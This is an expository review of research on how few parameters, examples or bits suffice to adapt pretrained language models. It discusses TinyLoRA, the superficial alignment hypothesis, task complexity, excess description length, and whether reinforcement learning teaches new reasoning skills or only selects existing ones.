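The singular value decomposition of W breaks the matrix into input directions (V), matching output directions (U) and the strength of each link between them (S). TinyLoRA keeps only the strongest few links, two in the main experiments. The Pᵢ are small fixed random matrices, and training adjusts only the numbers vᵢ. Many weight matrices can share the same numbers, so the whole model can have as few as one trained number. The update can only mix, in new proportions, the directions that were already strongest in each matrix after earlier training.

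The main test was GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, 7,500 of them for training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made three passes through the training problems, attempting each problem four times per pass, and reinforcement learning rewarded the attempts whose final answer was exactly right. Training 13 parameters of 16 bits each (26 bytes) brought the model's accuracy to 91%, and training 120 brought it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate given solutions, reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

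Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because a written solution contains many details that don't matter, such as its wording, and imitation has to fit all of them. A reward carries much less information, but all of it concerns whether the answer is right. They acknowledge that imitation might do better with solutions the model had written itself. The number of parameters needed therefore depends on the training method as well as the objective, and changing only a few can still take a lot of training. The 13 parameters took about 90,000 attempts to train.

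The gain from training those parameters is less clear than the headline suggests. The paper's text puts the untrained model at 76%, which makes the gain 15 points. A table in the same paper gives the untrained model 88.2% and the 13-parameter version 91.8%, a gain of under 4 points. If 88.2% is the right baseline, supervised fine-tuning with 13 parameters made the model worse. The 76% could be a slip, since the table gives 76.0% as the score of a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. But both figures could also be correct, because the 88.2% comes from another team's evaluation, and such scores can depend on the prompt and the expected answer format. In that case, most of the 15 points were available without any training.

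The case for tiny updates therefore rests more on harder problems, where the untrained models had more room to improve. The next table shows average scores on six mathematics tests after training on difficult problems. The last column is the share of full training's improvement that the small update achieved.

| Model | Untrained | Parameters trained | Score | Score with all trained | Share of gain |
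|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 16 | 37.1 | 48.0 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 252 | 45.0 | 48.0 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 13 | 50.1 | 55.2 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 196 | 53.2 | 55.2 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | 196 | 43.7 | 59.5 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | 392 | 52.8 | 59.5 | 70% |

The shares are approximate because the untrained and fully trained scores again come from the other team, but a gain of nearly 10 points from 26 bytes is still substantial.

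The label "Instruct" marks models that had already been through instruction tuning. Their developers had trained them to answer questions rather than continue text, so changing 13 parameters accomplished only the last step of the redirection. The 7-billion-parameter model without that label got a much smaller share of its gain from 196 parameters. Its training on mathematics also differed from that of the others, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

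Meta's Llama models needed about ten times as many updated parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and updating fewer than five parameters barely improved Llama. Morris and colleagues think the cause may lie in the architecture or the pretraining, and mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems before. A description of the GSM8K task is equally long for both families, so the difference must come from the models themselves. That fits the reuse reading, though Llama may just have started out worse at arithmetic and needed to improve more.

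### Larger models and fewer examples

The number of parameters needed for a given share of the gain fell as Qwen models grew, just as intrinsic dimension had fallen in the older models. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports a similar trend in the number of examples. Fine-tuning on 29 of R1's solutions was enough to bring out substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting such solutions. The large model still made substantial gains when fine-tuned with a rank-one adapter that had 0.03% as many parameters, which suggests that the difference wasn't due to larger models having more parameters to train.

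The 7-billion-parameter model's result doesn't show that it lacked the ability, because reinforcement learning that changed just 13 parameters improved a model of the same family and size on hard mathematics. Although the tests and the amount of training differed, plausibly the smaller model could solve more problems with its own methods but couldn't make use of R1's. If so, a failure to redirect a model with little data can be due to the examples as much as to the model.

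### Which parameters to change

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) trained randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 of them closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one, and closing 95% of it took thousands to tens of thousands. The relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap closed followed a logistic curve across several task types and model families. The paper treats these counts as upper bounds and proposes them as a possible way to distinguish elicitation, which brings out a skill the model already has, from teaching, which gives it a new one.

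That proposal requires the number of parameters that must change to depend on the skill, not the training method. Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, found a case where it depends on the method. They froze matrix A in a LoRA adapter and trained only a limited number of entries in matrix B. With supervised fine-tuning, training randomly placed entries usually worked nearly as well as training the whole adapter. With reinforcement learning on base models, which have had no instruction tuning, training random entries had almost no effect. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 9.5% of GSM8K before training and 9.8% after training 10,000 random entries. When they instead chose the 10,000 entries using a quick calculation on sample problems, the model solved 64.2%, slightly more than with the whole adapter.

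The difference comes from how the training steps add up. In supervised fine-tuning, each step pushes the parameters in nearly the same direction as the last, and in the 7-billion-parameter model 93% of this push accumulated. In reinforcement learning, the directions of the steps were almost unrelated and only 18% accumulated, so a randomly chosen parameter mostly moved back and forth. The calculation takes less than ten seconds and picks out parameters that the sample problems push consistently or strongly.

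Instruction-tuned models gave mixed results. On a set of competition problems, random entries raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score from 43.6% to 50.2%, nearly as much as the whole adapter did, but they lowered its score on GSM8K. Random placement can also fail when a model already earns frequent rewards. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 79.3% of GSM8K before training, and 50,000 random entries added only 0.3 points.

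Ten thousand parameters can therefore achieve less than thirteen. Each of TinyLoRA's parameters moves whole matrices along their strongest directions, while an entry of B affects very little. Even one parameter could turn any pretrained model into any fine-tuned version of it, if it controlled movement along the straight line between the two. All the learning would then be in the choice of line. A parameter count is therefore informative only if the directions don't depend on the task, as in Aghajanyan and colleagues' method and in TinyLoRA. Sehanobish and Lovering's entries don't meet this condition, because they were chosen by looking at the task, and specifying 10,000 positions among the adapter's roughly 20 million takes about 124,000 bits. Researchers have since tried to measure the information directly, for example with the excess description length used in *Bits That Count*.

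### What a small update can hold

Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, which is too few to store the answers to 7,500 problems and surely too few to store a method for turning English sentences into arithmetic. Nearly everything the redirected model uses to solve the problems must therefore come from the original model and the fixed procedure for applying the update.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turned this limit into a guarantee about new problems. Suppose that an update takes C bits to write down and that training used m problems. With smaller terms left out, their result is that, with high probability,

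accuracy on new problems ≥ accuracy in training − √(C · ln 2 / 2m)

An update of 6,000 bits trained on 456,000 problems, for example, would lose at most about 7 points. To get such small updates, Zhu and colleagues trained a large adapter on Qwen3.5-4B with reinforcement learning, then trained a TinyLoRA version to imitate it and rounded each parameter to one of five values. The small versions kept 84 to 97% of the large ones' accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Morris and colleagues had tested only mathematics and weren't sure their findings would extend to other fields.

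The guaranteed accuracy was higher than the original model's in all four fields, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that training gave the model new capabilities that generalise. The guarantee supports the claim that the capabilities generalise, but it can't establish that they are new, because the formula counts only the bits in the update and not those in the pretrained model. The guarantee would also hold if the update had only brought out a skill the model already had, which seems more likely the smaller the update is.

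Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the model may already store the knowledge it needs and only have to change its style, for instance by giving longer answers. The cues that Ward and colleagues found in their adapter are at least compatible with this.

But a few bits could also direct something other than a stored skill. A short code selects a record in a jukebox, and an address that isn't much longer is enough for a satellite navigator to work out a route. The length of the input doesn't show which kind of machine is receiving it. The difference appears with new requests, because the navigator can plan a route that nobody has driven, but the jukebox can't play a song it doesn't contain.

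The equivalent for a language model would be an objective that is short to state but rare in the training data, such as solving the GSM8K problems with every number written in base 9. A researcher could train TinyLoRA updates of increasing size on the original and base-9 problems, then compare what fraction of the gain from full fine-tuning each size achieves. Using fractions would partly allow for any difference in difficulty. Target-neutrality predicts similar curves, apart from the few extra bits needed to state the change of base, while the reuse reading predicts that the base-9 version would need far more parameters. The studies of small updates have instead used familiar targets such as paraphrases, school mathematics and programming, for which both views predict that few parameters are needed.

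## Counting the bits needed to adapt a model

Parameter count is a poor measure of what it takes to redirect a model, because thirteen well-placed parameters can change a model more than ten thousand scattered ones. Counting bits avoids this problem and puts prompts, training examples and adapters on one scale. Researchers began counting bits partly to settle an argument about how much a model learns after pretraining.

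### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. "Alignment" here means training a model to respond helpfully to requests, not the broader problem of giving AI systems acceptable goals. The hypothesis is the reuse reading applied to one redirection, from continuing text to answering people.

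If the hypothesis is right, a few good examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts with careful responses. They took 750 of these from online communities such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves. Crowd workers compared the fine-tuned model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, and tended to prefer its answers to those of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. When the researchers checked 20 answers to requests unlike any in the training set, four failed, compared with six of the 50 in their main sample.

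A thousand examples can't teach a network to plan trips, write recipes and give advice to parents, so nearly all of that knowledge must have come from pretraining. But answering questions the way Stack Exchange and wikiHow do is a very familiar objective for a model trained on web pages, so both readings predict that redirecting a model to it will be easy. It is also unclear whether 1,000 examples is a small amount of information. They contained about 750,000 tokens, which is 1.5 million bits even at two bits per token, far more than the 208 bits in a thirteen-parameter TinyLoRA update.

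### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the vague terms in the hypothesis with lengths of programs. A task T, in their definition, consists of a set of possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring outputs. For GSM8K, the inputs are school maths problems and a correct answer scores 1. If δ is the average score that a program has to reach, then

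C(T_δ) = length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

C(T_δ | θ) = the same length when the program can also read a model's parameters θ

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

C(T_δ) is the task's complexity, and C(T_δ | θ) is its complexity conditional on the model. The difference between them is the information that the model contains about the task. It can't be negative, because a program can ignore the model. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that for many useful tasks C(T_δ) is high and C(T_δ | θ) is low.

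C(T_δ | θ) is the number of bits needed to redirect the model, but nobody can calculate it exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. Researchers can get an upper limit by writing a program, running it and reporting its length. A useful upper limit is hard to find for C(T_δ), because the program has to solve maths problems without a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore didn't estimate I(T_δ; θ).

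They turned each way of adapting a model into a short Python script plus whatever data the script needs. A script for few-shot prompting contains worked examples and places them in front of each question. A script for fine-tuning contains training examples and trains the model on them before it answers any questions. A script for an adapter contains the adapter's trained weights, usually at 16 bits each. Standard software libraries don't count towards a script's length.

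The scripts use the model itself to compress the examples they store. A text to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so 50 tokens with a probability of one quarter each take 100 bits. Less predictable text takes more bits, so a script with examples of an unfamiliar task is longer than one for a familiar task, even if the model needs no more examples to learn it.

The length also leaves out the work of finding the program. The adapters for GSM8K were trained on 395,000 examples, but the finished program contains only the adapter.

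### Short programs for familiar tasks

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three pretrained models with published weights, data and training code. Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. The script makes up about 2,800 to 3,700 of those bits, depending on the method, so the part specific to maths problems is about 650 to 1,500 bits, as much as one or two sentences of uncompressed text. Similarly, a program of 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3-7B's score on English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations.

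Further improvement took far more information. A program of about 1.2 million bits, about 275 times as long, brought Olmo3-32B to 78.4% on GSM8K, a gain of 6 points. Even longer programs improved the score very little.

If a model's competence is neutral between targets, the program only has to state the objective, so performance on this curve should jump to its maximum once the program is long enough to do that. On GSM8K, Olmo3-32B comes fairly close to this pattern, but Olmo3-7B was still far below its best score with programs of 100,000 bits and needed about 5 million bits to reach it.

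The longest programs in the study are probably much longer than they need to be. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, kept improving on GSM8K until the program reached about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits. That is roughly the size of all its parameters at 16 bits each, so this program replaced the whole model with a fine-tuned one. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the compressed training set at about 3 × 10⁷ bits. A program that contained this data and repeated the same fine-tuning should, in principle, produce the same model at less than a thousandth of the length.

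Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis had objected that performance on many tasks keeps improving well beyond a few examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that a task can be simple at 72% and complex at 80%, which is why their definition includes δ. The reply is fair, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute. They don't specify how long a program can be and still count as short, and the hypothesis requires only that short programs exist for "many" tasks.

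### Before and after post-training

To find out what pretraining contributes, the researchers also adapted Olmo3-7B starting from random parameters. Their best score on GSM8K was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% from the pretrained model. On IFEval, which tests instructions a program can check, such as avoiding commas, the best scores were 26.6% from random parameters and 68.5% from the pretrained model.

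The 1.1% is the most their training methods achieved, but a program of that length could score higher. Their longest programs specify every parameter, so one of them could have replaced the random weights with those of the adapted pretrained model and scored 67.6%. Their training methods couldn't find those weights from the fine-tuning data alone. The comparison shows that most of the information needed for GSM8K came from pretraining, but it doesn't give C(T_δ).

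Post-training, the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning done after pretraining, made the programs much shorter. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits hardly improved a model's scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training gives easy access to the strong performance that pretraining makes possible.

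However, the post-training data included the training sets for both GSM8K and IFEval, which the researchers acknowledge may partly explain the collapse. The developers had in effect moved information about these two tasks from the program into the model. The short programs for these tasks are therefore little evidence of how easily the model could be redirected to other tasks. The Olmo3 family's post-training used about 180 gigabytes of text, none of which counts towards the length of the later programs.

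### Excess description length

A short program doesn't show whether a model already had a skill or learned it from a small amount of data. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) try to separate eliciting an existing skill from teaching a new one by measuring how much a model learns from its training data that helps it with new examples.

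Suppose two people have identical copies of a model and the same list of inputs, but only one has the correct labels. She sends the labels one at a time, using the model's current predictions as a code, so that a label with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. After each label, both people train their copies on it in the same way. At the end, both have the same trained model, although she never sent any parameters. The total number of bits is the sum of the model's losses on each label just before it trained on that label.

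Some of those bits don't reflect learning, because even the final model can't predict new labels perfectly. The excess description length (EDL) subtracts them:

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L_test)

ℓᵢ is the loss on label i before the model trains on it, and L_test is the fully trained model's average loss on new examples.

Two hypothetical models each train on 1,000 yes-or-no labels and finish with a test loss of 0.1 bits. The first has a loss of 1 bit, the same as guessing, on each of the first five labels and 0.1 bits on all the others. Its excess loss is 0.9 bits on each of those five labels, so its EDL is 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 bits. The second model's loss falls in a straight line from 1 bit to 0.1 over all 1,000 labels. Its excess loss averages 0.45 bits per label, so its EDL is about 450 bits. The second model therefore extracted about a hundred times as much information from the same number of labels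 to reach the same test loss. This suggests that the first model only needed to learn which of its existing skills to use.

Donoway and colleagues also expect the two cases to respond differently to more data. In elicitation, EDL per example should fall steadily as the dataset grows, because the first few examples are enough to identify the skill. In teaching, it may rise at first. Their example is a task with K separate concepts, each of which the model has to see once. With few examples, most concepts are still missing and the test loss stays high, so little of what the model has seen helps it with new examples. EDL per example peaks when the number of examples is about 1.8 times K, then falls.

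They also argue that a single yes-or-no label can remove many bits of uncertainty by eliminating every rule but one. This is possible but rare. If a learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely and one label eliminates all but one, the other 1,023 must all have predicted the opposite answer. The learner therefore gave that label a probability of 1 in 1,024, so it took ten bits to send. On average, a yes-or-no label provides at most one bit about which rule is right, so choosing among 1,024 rules takes at least ten labels on average. A written answer can provide many more bits because there are far more than two possible answers. One worked solution could therefore be enough for a model to identify which of many known tasks it should do.

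*Bits That Count* reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching for comparable performance, and that a few bits from a single example are often enough to bring out much of a model's best performance. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and following instructions. In a preview of related experiments, Donoway and colleagues describe teaching a model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and then measuring how much information the model needs for a task that uses that skill. Teaching the skill first reduced the information needed by a factor of 10 to 100.

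This intervention is better evidence than a comparison between tasks, because it changes only the earlier training and keeps the target the same. It shows that much of the difficulty of redirecting a model depends on whether the model already has the relevant skill, in line with the reuse reading. But this is compatible with target-neutrality, since a neutral system that couldn't multiply would also have to learn how. The experiment therefore shows that added competence makes a redirection easier, but leaves open whether that competence favours some goals over others.

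### Why random labels score near zero

If someone labels examples by tossing a coin, the best possible prediction gives each of the two labels a probability of one half, for a loss of one bit per example. Sending 1,000 such labels takes 1,000 bits. The final model will also lose one bit per label on new examples, because the old tosses don't help predict the new ones. The EDL is therefore 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. Donoway and colleagues report that the EDL fell to nearly zero when they shuffled the labels in real training data.

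A model can still memorize those 1,000 labels, which takes a lot of training and puts up to 1,000 bits into its parameters. Task complexity counts those bits, but EDL leaves them out because they don't help with anything new. EDL is therefore a good measure of learning but a poor measure of redirection in general, since it is almost zero when a model is trained to reproduce an arbitrary list.

The result also assumes that the model starts with nearly even predictions. A pretrained model that sees film reviews with random labels will at first predict labels that match the reviews, and be confidently wrong about half the time. Unlearning this habit from pretraining improves its predictions on new examples, and that improvement alone puts its EDL somewhat above zero.

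### The counting limit

For arbitrary lists, counting gives a minimum number of bits that applies to every model. A string of b bits has 2^b possible values, so a fixed procedure that turns each value into an adapted version of a given model can produce at most 2^b versions. This limit holds whether the bits encode a prompt, training data or an adapter, and however capable the model is.

Now take a list of 10,000 questions with yes-or-no answers chosen by coin tosses. There are 2^10,000 possible answer lists. An adapted model that only has to get 90% right will do for many of them, namely all those that differ from its own answers in at most 1,000 places. The number of such lists is at most 2^(10,000 · H(0.1)), where

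H(0.1) = −0.1 · log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 · log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.469

To cover every possible list, the number of versions times the number of lists that each one covers must be at least 2^10,000. This gives

b ≥ 10,000 · (1 − 0.469) ≈ 5,300 bits

The same calculation gives about 290 bits for 60% accuracy and 10,000 bits for a perfect score. Choosing a better model can't help with most lists, because with 5,200 bits any given model can reach 90% on fewer than one list in 2¹⁰⁰. The 5,300 bits required for 90% are also several times what Olmo3-32B needed, not counting the script, to go from a low score on school maths to 72.2%.

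So no model can be redirected to every target with only a few bits, and for any model nearly all targets require many. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove a related result, that for any length there is a task whose complexity exceeds it. Their result is about programs without a model, but counting shows that some tasks still need long programs even with access to a fixed model.

None of this is evidence against target-neutrality, since even a perfectly neutral system would have to be given the 10,000 answers. A model needs fewer bits to adapt to maths problems than to coin tosses, but this doesn't support the reuse reading either, since the rule "give the correct answer" is much shorter than the list of 10,000 answers. A fair comparison therefore starts by subtracting the length of the target's description, as proposed in Section 1.

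### Beyond the description

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Vergara-Browne and colleagues show that changing the machine that runs the programs alters every task's complexity by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be very large. If the pretrained model were built into the machine, the model's tendencies would become part of the language. Familiar targets would then have shorter descriptions than strange ones, and the remainder would be zero by definition. The baseline therefore has to be a language that doesn't depend on the model being tested.

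Random sequences provide such a baseline. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters to memorize sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token takes 11 bits to describe, so a sequence takes 704, whatever the model has already learned. If the adapted model could encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits, they counted each bit saved as a bit stored. Adapters of different designs stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter. At those rates, remembering the 10,000 coin tosses at 90% accuracy would take roughly 1,600 to 2,700 parameters.

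Pretrained models started at a disadvantage. Before training on the sequences, the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-0.5B needed 1,068 bits to encode one, about 50% more than the sequence's own description, because it assigned higher probability to ordinary text. The adapter had to remove that excess before it could store anything.

Tan and colleagues then compared adapters on two small networks of the same design, one pretrained on Wikipedia text and the other left with random parameters. The adapters stored 2.80 bits per parameter on the pretrained network and 0.71 on the random one, but the random network's outputs were so small that it couldn't give any token a probability above about 2%. When the researchers gave each network one trainable number that scaled its outputs, the adapters stored 2.96 bits per parameter on the pretrained network and 3.23 on the random one. In a wider comparison,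 four of five adapter designs stored 2 to 7% more on the random network than on the pretrained one, and the fifth stored 31% more.

Pretraining was therefore slightly harmful for targets without any structure. Strict target-neutrality rules out even slight harm, but most of these differences are within the few per cent that Yudkowsky's looser version allows. However, the networks had only 2.2 million parameters, and a random sequence is an unusual target because no skill helps with it. The two readings disagree most about structured targets that people rarely write about.

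The reversed labels in Kossen and colleagues' prompts are one such target, and they take one bit to state, just as the A and B labels do. If a model gives the usual label a probability of 95%, encoding the first reversed label takes −log₂ 0.05, or about 4.3 bits. Encoding the first A or B label takes one bit if the model gives both equal probability. Adding up these differences over training, until both versions reach the same accuracy, would give the number of extra bits the reversal needs because of the model's habits. The main tasks for which Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured program lengths, GSM8K, translation and IFEval, include no such pair of versions.

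## Whether reinforcement learning adds skills or selects them

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured how long a program must be to adapt a model, but not how much work it takes to find that program. Reinforcement learning searches for it among the model's own attempts, so it can reward only what the model has already produced at least once. Some researchers conclude that reinforcement learning only selects among skills the model got from pretraining, which is a strict form of the reuse reading. Others have used it to train models to solve problems that the original models almost never solved.

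### The training loop

In each round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to a question, and a program usually scores each one 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it isn't. Most of the studies below used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the other answers to the same question:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) ÷ (standard deviation of R)

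Rᵢ is the score of answer i, and training raises that answer's probability if Aᵢ is positive and lowers it if Aᵢ is negative. If one of eight answers is right, Aᵢ is about 2.6 for that answer and about −0.4 for each wrong one. If all eight are wrong, their scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question. How often that happens depends on coverage, the probability the pretrained model already gives to the desired behaviour.

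### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a question that the model gets right with probability p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of all possible batches of k that contain no correct answer. With 2 correct answers out of 100 and k = 10, the estimate is 19.1%. The simpler formula, using the observed 2%, gives 18.3%, and it underestimates on average. A test's score is the average of the estimates for its questions.

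Pass@k is ordinary accuracy at k = 1, but at large k it comes closer to measuring which problems the model can solve at all, which is what the dispute is about.

### Pretrained models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. They counted a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts was correct. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the original models caught up and then overtook them on all the tests as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Similarly, during a single training run, accuracy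 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

Training could raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a test has two problems, and the original model solves one 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 95% and lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy rises from 16% to 47.5%, but with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

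Lucky guesses could inflate the pretrained models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. The pretrained model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 school-level problems that it answered correctly less than 5% of the time. On a harder competition, it had done so for five of the six problems they could judge. A program is unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck, and the curves for programming crossed as well.

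Yue and colleagues found no such ceiling for distillation, which fine-tunes a model on solutions written by a stronger one. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions by DeepSeek's R1 scored higher than the original at every k. They conclude that reinforcement learning, as developers currently practise it, makes good solutions more frequent but stays within the limits of the original model. They leave open whether better exploration or much longer training would change this.

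Taken literally, such a limit means little, because a language model gives every text some probability and even random typing would produce a proof with enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, but respond that the pretrained models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number for a developer to run. Their claim is therefore about what a model can solve with a realistic amount of sampling, and testing it requires problems that the original model fails to solve in that many attempts.

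### Composing known functions

Liu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that, after unusually long training on a wide range of tasks, their model solved some problems that the original model failed however often they sampled from it. But with ordinary tests, it is hard to know what the pretraining data contained.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided that difficulty by inventing the skills. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings, for example by reordering or filtering characters, and gave each a meaningless name such as func_16. They first gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the definitions and had it solve examples. They then kept its correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on these examples, so that it had to memorize what each function did. Next they trained it by reinforcement learning on nested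 pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)), with the definitions hidden and a reward only for the correct final string. The test problems used only functions that had not appeared in these pairs.

After reinforcement learning on pairs of nested functions, and nothing deeper, accuracy on three nested functions rose from 5% to about 30%, and on four from 1% to 15%. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on those to about 90% but left it below 25% on pairs and near zero on anything deeper. If errors were independent, a model that applies one function correctly 90% of the time should get 81% of pairs right. The model trained on single functions therefore lacked something other than knowledge of the functions, and training on pairs supplied it.

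The reward mattered as well as the problems. Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs, which trains the model to imitate its own correct solutions. That model reached 15% on pairs, compared with 64% with reinforcement learning, and never passed 2.6% on three functions. The composing skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. Accuracy on three-step problems rose to 35% without any training on composed Countdown problems, though the model had to know the single steps of Countdown beforehand.

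Yuan and colleagues think the crossing curves come partly from tests on which the original model already does well, so training gives it little incentive to learn anything new. On the harder nested problems, where the original's pass@k was near zero, reinforcement learning raised pass@k substantially. This is the best evidence here that reinforcement learning can do more than reorder answers, but the model sometimes solved pairs before that training, so there were already successes to reward.

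Other experiments on composition fit this explanation. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on them above 69%, but that models that had mastered two skills usually failed problems that required both. *Select and Improve* (2026) used problems that chained several calculations over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations helped greatly if the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. If it hadn't, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could do each calculation separately.

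*Select and Improve* notes a tension with the string-function result. Differences in coverage might explain much of it. Yuan and colleagues rewarded success on pairs, which their model could sometimes get right by accident, while the other experiment rewarded only chains of three or more. A model that has never chained anything would rarely earn that reward. Transfer in the opposite direction seems easier, since *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on composed tasks also improves the individual skills.

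### Sharper steps

A model can also start solving long problems by becoming more reliable at each step, without learning anything about how to combine steps. If a solution has M steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole solution succeeds with probability p^M. In a five-step example from *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), raising the success rate of each step from 30% to 70% raises that of the whole solution from about 0.24% (0.3⁵) to about 17% (0.7⁵), an increase of about seventyfold.

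The researchers tested this with four invented systems of calculation. In one, movements along a line have lengths written in base 7, with the letters a to g standing for the digits 0 to 6. FWD(ad) means 3 steps forward and BACK(ef) means 33 steps back, so together they make BACK(ec), or 30 steps back. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations only, with 3,200 examples per system, and tested them on problems with two to five operations.

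To decide what counted as new, they sampled 128 answers to each test problem. After training, 22.6% of the problems that an original model had got wrong all 128 times became solvable, defined as being answered correctly at least one time in eight. Average accuracy on these newly solvable problems was 60%. Success on whole problems also followed the product of the step probabilities fairly closely, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

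Wang and colleagues take this as proof of new capabilities, but by their own arithmetic, that label depends on how many attempts the original model gets. A problem with a true success rate of 0.24% has a 73% chance of yielding no correct answer in 128 attempts. With 1,024 attempts, the original model would solve it at least once about 92% of the time. Yue and colleagues could therefore count the same problem as one the original model could already solve. The two groups disagree more about how rare a behaviour must be to count as absent than about what training did.

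The improvement from training on single steps alone also seems to conflict with the string-function results, where training on single functions hardly helped. Perhaps the models had different weaknesses in the two tasks. They were unreliable at the single steps of the invented calculations at first, with rewards near zero, so improving those steps removed the main obstacle. They applied single string functions correctly about 90% of the time but failed at chaining them.

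Sharpening also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations that they had previously done well, because training maximizes the average reward and doesn't preserve every skill. The Qwen models lost little. Such losses could lower pass@k at large k, as in the two-problem example above.

### A few uncertain tokens

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, token by token. They had the original model write solutions to mathematics problems and checked which token the trained model would have preferred at each position, given the same preceding text. In four pairs of models, the two disagreed at only about 1 to 4% of positions. At those positions, the trained model's choice was on average a little below second in the original model's ranking, and the original model was much less certain, with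 an entropy 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere.

According to the paper's text, the trained model never preferred a token outside the original model's top five, but the paper's table shows that it did at 0.01 to 0.12% of positions. This discrepancy hardly affects the interpretation that the original model already ranks the right continuations highly and training needs to change its choice only at a few points where continuations diverge.

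To show that these choices cause the improvement, Akgül and colleagues let the original model write and replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two models disagreed. This reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, as expected, because both models always picked their most likely token and replacing every disagreement almost guarantees the trained model's own solution. A more informative test used only the original model's uncertainty to decide where to use the trained model's token. This matched the trained model's accuracy in one of four pairs, came close in another, and recovered part of the gain in the other two, while intervening on 1.2 to 8.3% of tokens.

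Akgül and colleagues then built a method without the reinforcement learning loop. It collects a few hundred solutions from the original model, finds the tokens where the model was uncertain, and trains the model to prefer the choices that led to correct answers. They report that it equals or beats full reinforcement learning on mathematics with roughly a thousandth of the compute. The method uses only problems that the original model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so the results are not evidence about skills that never appear in the original model's solutions.

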